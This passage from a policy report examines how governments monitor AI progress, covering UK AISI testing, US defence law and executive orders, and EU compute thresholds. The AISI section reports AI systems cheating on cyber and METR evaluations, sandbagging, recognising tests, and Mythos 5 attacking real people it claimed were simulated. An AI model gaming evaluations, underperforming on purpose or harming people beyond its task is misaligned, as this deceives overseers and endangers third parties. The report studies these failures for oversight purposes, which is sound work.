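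Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that threatening to attack a rival's AI project deters the rival only if states can tell when it is close to superintelligence. A state that watches chips and data centres may miss an advance in algorithms, and one that misreads what it sees may attack a harmless project. DeepSeek's rise supports his concern about missed advances. Most foreign governments overlooked the company even though it had published its work and operated in a major technology centre, and a secret project would be harder to find.

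Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could point out that intelligence agencies have spies and intercepted messages as well as public sources. An attempt at decisive superiority would also probably involve more people and chips than DeepSeek had. But agencies would need to know how capable the system was and how soon it would be ready, which even its developers may not know.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on what follows from this uncertainty. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before general AI arrives, when states cannot judge each other's abilities or intentions. She draws on the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its rival cannot tell whether the weapons are defensive, and both end up less safe. She notes that deep uncertainty between the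 United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises from 1945 to 1962. She concludes that fast progress that rivals can observe might be safer than slow progress in secret. General AI could then help leaders predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

Kreps's argument depends mostly on the assumption that governments and rival companies will be able to see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of ability, even if the details stay private. She admits that China might prefer secrecy, and that a state could lose by opening up if its rival does not. The record so far suggests that outsiders can observe released models fairly well but unreleased ones hardly at all. She estimates that full general AI is 15 to 30 years away, which also implies a long period of uncertainty unless development becomes much faster than she expects.

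Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies already test their models for less time than they did two years earlier, partly because of competition, and he expects states to cut corners in the same way. He also predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short, but governments will have little time to build the means of observation Kreps relies on.

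Two other contributions concern deterrence. Karl Mueller, like Mitre, warns that a false belief about a rival's AI could provoke an attack. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control can correct such beliefs, because military and civilian AI are often identical and inspectors would need access to a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military systems recognisable, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Even then, a state could hide how capable those systems were.

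Better monitoring might prevent some mistakes of this kind. Hannas and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and they warn that taking Chinese boasts about AI at face value could start a similar race. Public sources are good enough to expose many empty boasts, but not to justify sabotage. An air force designing an aircraft for 2038 would plan in much the same way whether China was level or a year behind, but a president considering an attack on a data centre would need to know what was running inside it that week.

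## The UK AI Security Institute's own testing

A government can also employ people to test AI itself. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments build their own teams to measure AI systems, and repeat the measurements often enough to see change. They pointed out that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads. For AI, governments mostly convened experts, which was too slow and haphazard. Whittlestone and Clark wanted them to measure:

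- AI systems already in use, for harmful bias, reliability in new conditions and possible misuse.
- Research, by counting papers, following benchmark results, and tracking the computing power, data and money that researchers use. Changes in these inputs might give earlier warning than changes in performance.
- The maturity of AI in fields that matter to the government, such as software that can attack or defend other software on its own. If research on attack surged, the government could spend more on defence.

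Universities and think tanks had already published some of this, but Whittlestone and Clark thought outside reports were not enough. These institutions lack access to government data, and some may not last. Officials who do the measuring can choose the questions policymakers need answered and advise other departments. Without public measurement, companies would probably fund measurements that suited their interests.

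Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should test only what an ordinary customer could buy. This part of their proposal is now outdated, because officials following it would have missed at least the first six weeks of OpenAI's internal work with Astra-class models.

### Access before release

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does much of what Whittlestone and Clark proposed, and can often test models before their public release. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within what is now the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes AISI's testing team as the biggest of any government-backed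 AI body in the world.

Companies let AISI's staff use a model over the internet, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. The safeguards matter because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

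For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. AISI published its first public overview in December 2025 and has since reported many results for individual models.

### Two years of results

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 models. Unless it states otherwise, AISI ran each task ten times per model.

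| Domain | What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success on apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Software | Success on tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions; experts scored 38% | Below experts (2022) | Up to 60% above experts |
| Laboratory work | Score on troubleshooting questions; experts scored 44% in biology | Below experts (before mid-2024) | Almost 90% above experts |
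| Self-replication | Success on 11 simplified tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Safeguards | Expert time needed to defeat protections against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

The comparisons with experts are relative. The experts, most of whom held PhDs in a relevant subject, scored 38% in biology, so a score 60% higher is about 61%. Even the best model missed many of the questions.

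A model that answers questions well may not be much help in making a weapon, so AISI also studied how much models help people. It asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model. AISI also reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence available on Mitre's "malicious mentor" problem, though AISI withheld details from the published account that would help an outsider check it.

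The self-replication tests cover the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers and keep running. Models did best at early steps, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and maintain access. An overall success rate of 60% therefore doesn't mean a model could complete the whole process 60% of the time. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

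AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. This makes the longer time in the table less reassuring, since the safeguards only stop attackers who give up sooner. The results also don't name models or companies, so they help an analyst judge how capable AI is and how fast it is improving, but not who is ahead.

### The cyber trend speeds up

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes.

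In November 2025, AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. This raised the implied annual growth from 2.8 times to almost six times. Leaving out any single model kept the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon would take about 23 months to go from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, and it completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its time, so this comparison could exaggerate the jump. AISI said it could not tell whether the two models' results were an isolated leap or part of a faster trend.

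The suite could no longer measure such models well, because its longest task takes 12 hours. AISI could calculate horizons for them only by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Without the limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to find where they begin to fail. The limit makes old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that raising such limits also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to improve, so the 4.7-month doubling time is specific to the 2.5-million-token limit.

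Other estimates are fairly close. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results. The firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found that offensive cyber ability had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. All three use METR's method, so they could share its faults, but a doubling time of eight months now looks too slow for planning.

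### From a 32-step attack to a hardened network

Real attackers have to combine many skills in one long operation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to attack, from exploring the network to taking full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

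In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need about a 96% chance of success on each one to finish three times in ten. A small gain in reliability on each step can therefore greatly increase how often a model finishes.

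| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

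Each version made only ten attempts, so the rise from three successes to six could easily be due to chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence of improvement.

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, a network with stronger protections and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The results came out on 1 December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models had to work out new techniques, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months preparing the test and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Five months is about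 one doubling time on the February trend, so a test designed for today's models may be easy for the newest models by the time it is finished.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That reasonably describes the models' abilities, because better software or human guidance could improve their performance, but it is less true of the danger to a real company. According to Help Net Security, the attack was easier because nobody was watching the network, an important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models also ran without their usual safeguards.

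Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* argues for scepticism on the grounds that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a fair warning against treating a test score as a forecast of harm. But the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 lacks dangerous cyber capabilities, because safeguards may have stopped some attackers and others may not have tried.

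### Why test dangers instead of generality?

AISI considers general AI plausible in the coming years, but it does not produce a score for generality. It mostly tests for abilities that could harm national security or public safety.

This has practical advantages. Security experts can agree on what an attacker would have to do to take over a network, whereas nobody agrees on a complete list of cognitive tasks. AISI can compare a model against people with ten years' experience of the same work, and other officials can act on the results. After Zero Energy, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A model's rise from 57% to 65% on a general scale would have given those organisations little idea of what to do.

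Separate tests also match several of Mitre's problems. The cyber results are relevant to the "wonder weapon", the biology results to the "malicious mentor", and the self-replication results to loss of control.

The tests have large gaps, though, as a measure of progress toward general AI. The models that improved at hacking also improved at biology and software, which is some evidence of broader ability. But AISI chose these areas because they are dangerous, so they are not a representative sample of human work. A model could do well in all of them and still be unable to run a supply chain. The cyber trend probably overstates overall progress, because AI tends to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check.

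AISI's main tests could also understate progress towards general AI. If AI became able to do most office work without getting better at hacking or biology, those tests might show very little. AISI's software tasks would catch some of the change, but the slower shift in national power that Mitre describes could be well under way before the dangerous abilities improved. In late 2025 AISI interviewed experts about the barriers to AI that could automate most cognitive work. Regular tests of those barriers would be a useful addition to its programme.

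### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for example by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more time. If the tester does this badly, a capable model looks weak. AISI admits that it often cannot retrain models for a task and does not always build special software around them, so it may underestimate what they can do.

Two weeks of work on the tools and instructions for one model raised its success on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points. The improved setup also needed only about 13% of the original token budget to reach a 25% success rate. A hostile state could spend much longer than two weeks, so testing may underestimate what it could do with the same model. In a warning system, an underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate because officials may think they have more time than they do.

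Other errors raise scores. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. As with METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, someone has to read the records of what a model did before a high score can be trusted.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sandbag when told to. It searched more than 2,700 records of past tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging unprompted, although a few recognised the test and acted differently. The search relied largely on what the models wrote as they worked, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasons.

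Hiding the nature of a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated environment on its research platform had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's countermeasures.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nothing in the test is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an AISI test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. When they recreated the situation, the model often claimed, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears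 to believe it is in a simulation.

These problems make low scores less reliable than high ones as measures of ability. A model can fail a test on purpose, but it can't break into a hardened network just by treating the network as fake.

### Access that companies can withdraw

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that it relies on the goodwill of the leading laboratories and that this arrangement has been under threat. The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* also describes its access as voluntary. A company could therefore offer an early or weaker version, allow too little time for testing, or stop cooperating just when its models became most dangerous. However, AISI can download open-weight models without asking.

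On 29 November, AISI's directors raised part of this problem with the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they warned that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some of them, so governments could learn about new abilities very late. They also said that using AI to develop AI could greatly speed up progress in 2027, though they were unsure of this and much of their evidence came from the companies' own figures.

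Inc. Russia reports that AISI plans to propose voluntary standards for monitoring models and for openness about automated research. These would help with companies that already cooperate. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for compulsory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and for legal protection for employees who reveal problems. Compulsory reporting would suit a warning system better, because a company with something alarming to hide is the least likely to volunteer it. But it would cover only companies that the UK government can compel to report, and most leading AI companies are American or Chinese.

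### Do the results reach the UK's risk assessment?

The UK ranks threats to the country in its National Security Risk Assessment, which is the basis for the public National Risk Register. Officials estimate how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those with an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. The assessment treats AI as a chronic risk, a lasting pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than an acute one that could cause a sudden emergency.

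A search of public documents found no evidence that AISI's results feed into either the assessment or the register. They may do so privately, since AISI has shared results within government from the start, but outsiders cannot tell whether The Last Ones or Zero Energy changed any entry. Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a government might set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government".

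AISI has other ways to reach decision-makers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review Zero Energy's design and published advice alongside the results. The prime minister's office published the directors' letter on 30 November, and The Jakarta Post reports that Burnham said the same day that the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI. These routes are fast but work best for dramatic findings. A regular risk assessment could also detect gradual changes that nobody thought important enough to write a letter about.

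The two-year limit suits AI poorly. If the cyber time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 34-fold in two years, so an assessment could be badly out of date well before the two years are up. An assessment written in 2026 would also leave out general AI arriving in 2030, even if officials thought it likely. People designing an aircraft for 2038 would need another source of long-term forecasts.

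Mengesha and colleagues see more promise in the National Capabilities Assessment, a separate exercise that in 2026 examined 23 of the government's abilities to respond to emergencies. It assesses whether the state could cope with a crisis, which officials can judge without knowing how likely the crisis is. For example, officials could work out now who would notice if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency shut the computers down.

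In a small trial, Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 government abilities against a range of AI crises and judged that all but one would generally need preparation. The ratings are weak evidence because the researchers made them, with at most two people rating each ability. The researchers also found no named body responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. Once the government names one, AISI can tell it what models can do.

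## US law and executive action on general AI

Britain has yet to name a body to prepare for AI crises, but the US Congress ordered one for its armed forces in December 2025 through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gave the secretary of defense until 1 April 2026 to set up a committee whose work explicitly includes general AI.

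### The Pentagon's steering committee

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Eleven other named officials sit on it, including the deputy chiefs of the armed services, the comptroller, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence. The secretary of defense can add people from elsewhere in the department.

These officials are senior enough to act on what they learn. If they expected much more capable AI by 2038, they could change the requirements for a combat aircraft and fund the changes. But only one of the 13 named posts, the chief digital and AI officer, is mainly about AI. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has no seat, although it has done some of the best public comparisons of Chinese and American models.

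The committee has six duties, which come down to three jobs:

- **Forecasting.** It has to analyse where AI is heading over several time horizons and which technologies could lead to general AI. Congress listed frontier models, AI agents, brain-inspired computing, new chip designs and the infrastructure for running AI at scale.
- **Assessing adversaries.** It has to judge how rivals may use AI, including any pursuit of general AI, and propose defences.
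- **Planning adoption and safeguards.** It has to write a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, work out how they would affect commanders, and propose safeguards, including ways for people to override AI.

The committee's report is due on 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part but may add a classified annex. Congress did not ask for particular measurements or warning thresholds, so a report that described trends only in general terms would probably comply.

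### A mandate on AGI without a definition

Section 1535 uses the term "artificial general intelligence" four times but doesn't define it. The only AI term it defines is "artificial intelligence", using the definition from the defence act for fiscal 2019. That definition is broad enough to include any artificial system that learns from data. DefenseScoop's news story on the bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, had to use IBM's definition of artificial general intelligence, a system that can match or exceed people "across any task".

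Senator Mike Rounds's bill, *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025), introduced five months earlier, did define it. The bill proposed a committee with the same members, reporting deadline and expiry date, but much else changed before the provision became law.

| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
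| Meaning of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None given |
| Technology | Its current trajectory | Its forecast trajectory over several time horizons |
| Rivals | Their progress toward AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Safeguards | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, including human override |
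| Money | New funding methods, such as purchase commitments and loans | Broad estimates of what AI will require |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Most of the changes are improvements. A forecast is more useful to a weapons planner than a description of current trends, and technical safeguards are harder to ignore than ethical principles. The main drawback is losing the definition. Rounds's wording did not specify which humans a system must match, and a half-trained model might already have the "potential" to match them, but his committee would at least have known what to look for. An official could argue that the best models of 2026 already met his definition, which covers "most" cognitive tasks. IBM's definition and the White House's 2016 definition would be much harder to meet.

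The committee's first duty has a similar problem, because it covers AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones. If "existing" means in existence when the act became law, GPT-6 Astra probably counts. If it means in existence at any given time, no system can count once it is built, because it is then an existing system itself.

There is a case for leaving the definition out, because Congress would struggle to amend a statute as quickly as AI changes, whereas the committee can write and revise its own definition. But unless the report defines general AI and includes a test for it, Congress will have no way to check claims about how near it is.

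### Has the committee met?

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in the Institute for Law & AI commentary *The NDAA*, found no public evidence as of 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting. A search of public documents found no later announcement. The lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that nothing has happened, because the Pentagon doesn't have to announce either step.

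Even if the committee is formed on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who may satisfy Congress's requirements while putting off the hardest disagreements. The schedule is also slow compared with AI progress. If AI's time horizon on software tasks doubles every four months, it will grow nearly sixfold in the ten months between the deadlines for creating the committee and submitting its report.

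At least one senator has tried to make the work more specific. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) reproduces a letter that Banks sent to Hegseth in March. He asked for a staff briefing within 60 days and suggested questions for the committee, including:

- How well can the Pentagon predict what a Chinese frontier model will do before its release?
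- What is its current estimate of the gap between the two countries, and what would make the estimate more precise?
- How would it detect that China was close to AI that could rapidly improve itself?
- Could it find a secret data centre from signs such as power, cooling and chip deliveries, and how might China hide them?

These questions are much better for monitoring than the duties in the statute, because some of the answers can later be shown to be wrong. If the Pentagon predicts the next DeepSeek model's score on a cyber test, anyone with access to the model can check the prediction a few months later. Banks also wanted the committee to tell intelligence agencies what to collect. His letter doesn't bind the Pentagon, and the committee could ignore all of it.

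The report will go to a different Congress from the one that asked for it. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts large changes in defence committee leadership and intense oversight of the Pentagon. If the report lacks detail, the new chairs will have eleven months to ask for more before the steering committee expires on 31 December 2027. No further report is due before then.

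### Proposals for fiscal 2027

Congress had not finished the next defence act by 1 December 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Congress had therefore not changed Section 1535.

The proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would go much further than the steering committee. It would give the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer a programme to prepare for general AI, with no expiry date. The officer would run a dedicated team to monitor China's progress continuously and write classified assessments at least once a year. The team would also keep a database of Chinese military AI programmes, important people, suppliers and expected timelines. This would resemble CSET's watchboard, but with access to secret intelligence.

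The amendment also addresses the shortage of expertise. At least half of the technical staff would need graduate training in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and staff would spend periods of at least 90 days at leading AI laboratories. The officer would have to set measurable targets for the programme and explain any missed targets to Congress.

Harrigan defines general AI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, autonomy, persuasion, research and self-improvement. These domains are more relevant to a defence ministry than school subjects would be. But the definition might exclude a system that could do most office work but had little expertise in weapons, even though such a system could transform a country's economy and therefore its military power.

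The Pentagon must describe several tiers of general AI and use them to guide intelligence collection and procurement, a requirement more useful than the definition. For example, an AI system reaching a certain tier in cyberattack could trigger a review of every aircraft's software. Officials could then debate in advance what each tier should trigger, rather than whether general AI had arrived in the middle of a crisis.

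### What the executive branch calls Super Intelligence

President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), agencies must use the new term, or "SI", in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law allows. The order does not apply to statutes, which only Congress can change.

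The order renames AI "Super Intelligence" in the executive branch but keeps the definition in section 9401(3) of the U.S. Congress' *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* (2021). That definition covers any machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence a real or virtual environment. The system must take in information about its surroundings, automatically turn it into a model, and use the model to produce options. The new term therefore includes spam filters, which read an email, compare it with patterns in earlier ones and recommend deleting it.

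Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, which made it due on 28 November. A search of public documents found no draft by early December. If the adviser repeats the existing wording, monitoring will not change. A stricter definition would contradict agencies' usage, because many systems they call Super Intelligence would not meet it.

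Companies may also have to use the term. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would soon make it mandatory. A binding rule would probably need a formal rulemaking process and could face a free-speech challenge in court, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

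Anyone who tracks US policy documents by keyword now has to search for both "Artificial Intelligence" and "Super Intelligence". The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register in June, still used the first term. By November, the Justice Department had a Super Intelligence Task Force that was taking over the work of its Artificial Intelligence Task Force.

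### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, days after meeting the heads of large AI companies, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, a Pentagon technology official, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The members include Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Wiles. The venture capitalist David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force will also consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

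The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027, the day after the Pentagon committee's report is due. Hegseth belongs to the Force and his deputy co-chairs the committee, so the two groups could easily agree on one forecast. If they don't, the government may publish two different official views of general AI in the same week.

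Putting the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, in charge helps monitoring because he can tell the agencies what to collect about foreign AI and take the findings straight to the president. He also oversees the annual threat assessment, whose short AI chapter could draw on the Force's work. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is neither an AI researcher nor a technology executive, though he once led a law firm's cybersecurity practice.

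The appointment also gives him conflicting jobs. As intelligence director, he has to report accurately on how far ahead or behind the United States is, but as head of the Force, he has to make sure it leads. An official with both jobs may find it awkward to report that American policy is failing, or that a rival is less of a threat than the policy assumes. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", but he needs to specify what the country must be first to do. It could be selling the most chatbots, deploying AI in the armed forces or building a system that outperforms people at everything, and each would require different evidence. The official term now covers all three, so using it no longer specifies which one is meant.

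The Force will leave industry as the main manager of risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which summarises the Journal's account of the charter. Another objection is that this relies on companies that understand their own models best but have commercial reasons to keep quiet about an alarming ability.

### Who has to report an incident?

Incidents can reveal abilities that benchmarks miss. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, and Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In both cases, the behaviour was arguably more informative than the scores. A government that received prompt reports of such incidents from every developer could compare them and identify patterns.

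The Force's charter does not create a reporting system of this kind. It calls for a review of how the government learns about AI-related hacks, breaches and other incidents, followed by recommendations for a better federal response under existing legal authorities. The limit to existing authorities probably rules out newly requiring companies to report, which would normally need an act of Congress. Clayton expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue", as in other industries. Hindustan Times reports that the Force may continue beyond 120 days or pass its work to a government agency, so a permanent system could still follow.

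The Justice Department may supply some information. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a group, announced on 5 November, that serves as the department's main contact with the Force. Prosecutors should, at the group's request, tell it when they want to open an investigation involving AI. This could produce evidence on the "malicious mentor" problem, since prosecutors would see what criminals had managed to do with a model. But prosecutors would miss anything that happened inside a laboratory and broke no law.

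Some people in Congress and outside it want stronger rules. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI that helps build new models with little human involvement. If the new version passed, companies might have to give officials some of the data on automated research that they now publish only by choice. Trahan's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to require incident reporting and to have the power to stop companies from deploying models that pose catastrophic risks.

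More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of serious AI incidents and inform Congress's response. It will rely on its members' informal contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. These contacts may provide information quickly, but they are a poor substitute for a duty to report because companies can decline to share what they know.

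### The EU's general-purpose AI model

The European Union avoids the term AGI. Its AI Act of 2024 instead regulates the "general-purpose AI model", which must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model need not match human performance on any of these tasks, so the definition covers models far short of general AI. This is sensible for a law meant to apply to products already on sale.

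"Significant generality" is as vague as the language in Section 1535, so in 2025 the European Commission published guidelines with a numerical threshold. A model normally meets the definition if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the definition if it does only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or forecasting the weather.

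A model that reaches a second threshold, 10²⁵ operations, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The Commission can therefore learn about a model before its release, which would not happen under any US federal definition discussed here.

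For a language model, a common estimate of the number of operations is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. DeepSeek's V3, the basis of R1, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 would have counted as general-purpose AI, because that is 33 times the threshold of 10²³ operations, but it would not have triggered the presumption of systemic risk, because it is only a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the upper threshold as a systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model.

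A fixed compute threshold, like a warning threshold set at a fixed number of chips, covers fewer models of a given ability as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 1.2 × 10²³ in 2028, just above the lower threshold. The Commission will therefore have to keep revising both thresholds.

The Act has two further gaps for security purposes. It exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and its definition leaves out models used for research and development before they go on the market. A company could therefore keep its best model for its own research and perhaps never have to report it.

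### GPT-6 Astra and a tank classifier

Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra and to a hypothetical Pentagon program shows what would be monitored under each definition. The Pentagon program only marks tanks in satellite photographs, and 600 analysts use it in their daily work.

Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems, meaning those with at least 500 users a year in the department. The requirement excludes systems used only for research, development or testing.

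| Rule | Astra | Tank classifier | What officials would monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Super Intelligence", under 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Yes | Yes | Nothing in particular; the term covers almost all AI |
| "Artificial intelligence" in Section 1535 | Yes | Yes | Rivals' uses of AI, including their tank classifiers |
| "AGI" in Section 1535 | Unclear | No, on any usual meaning | Whatever the committee decides |
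| AGI in Rounds's bill | Arguable | No | Technology and rivals moving toward general AI |
| AGI in Harrigan's amendment | Arguable | No | China's progress toward general AI and advanced military AI |
| "Major" system in Section 1533 | Only with 500 Pentagon users | Yes | Performance and security of AI in service |
| EU general-purpose AI model | Yes | No | Documentation, plus risks and incidents for the largest models |

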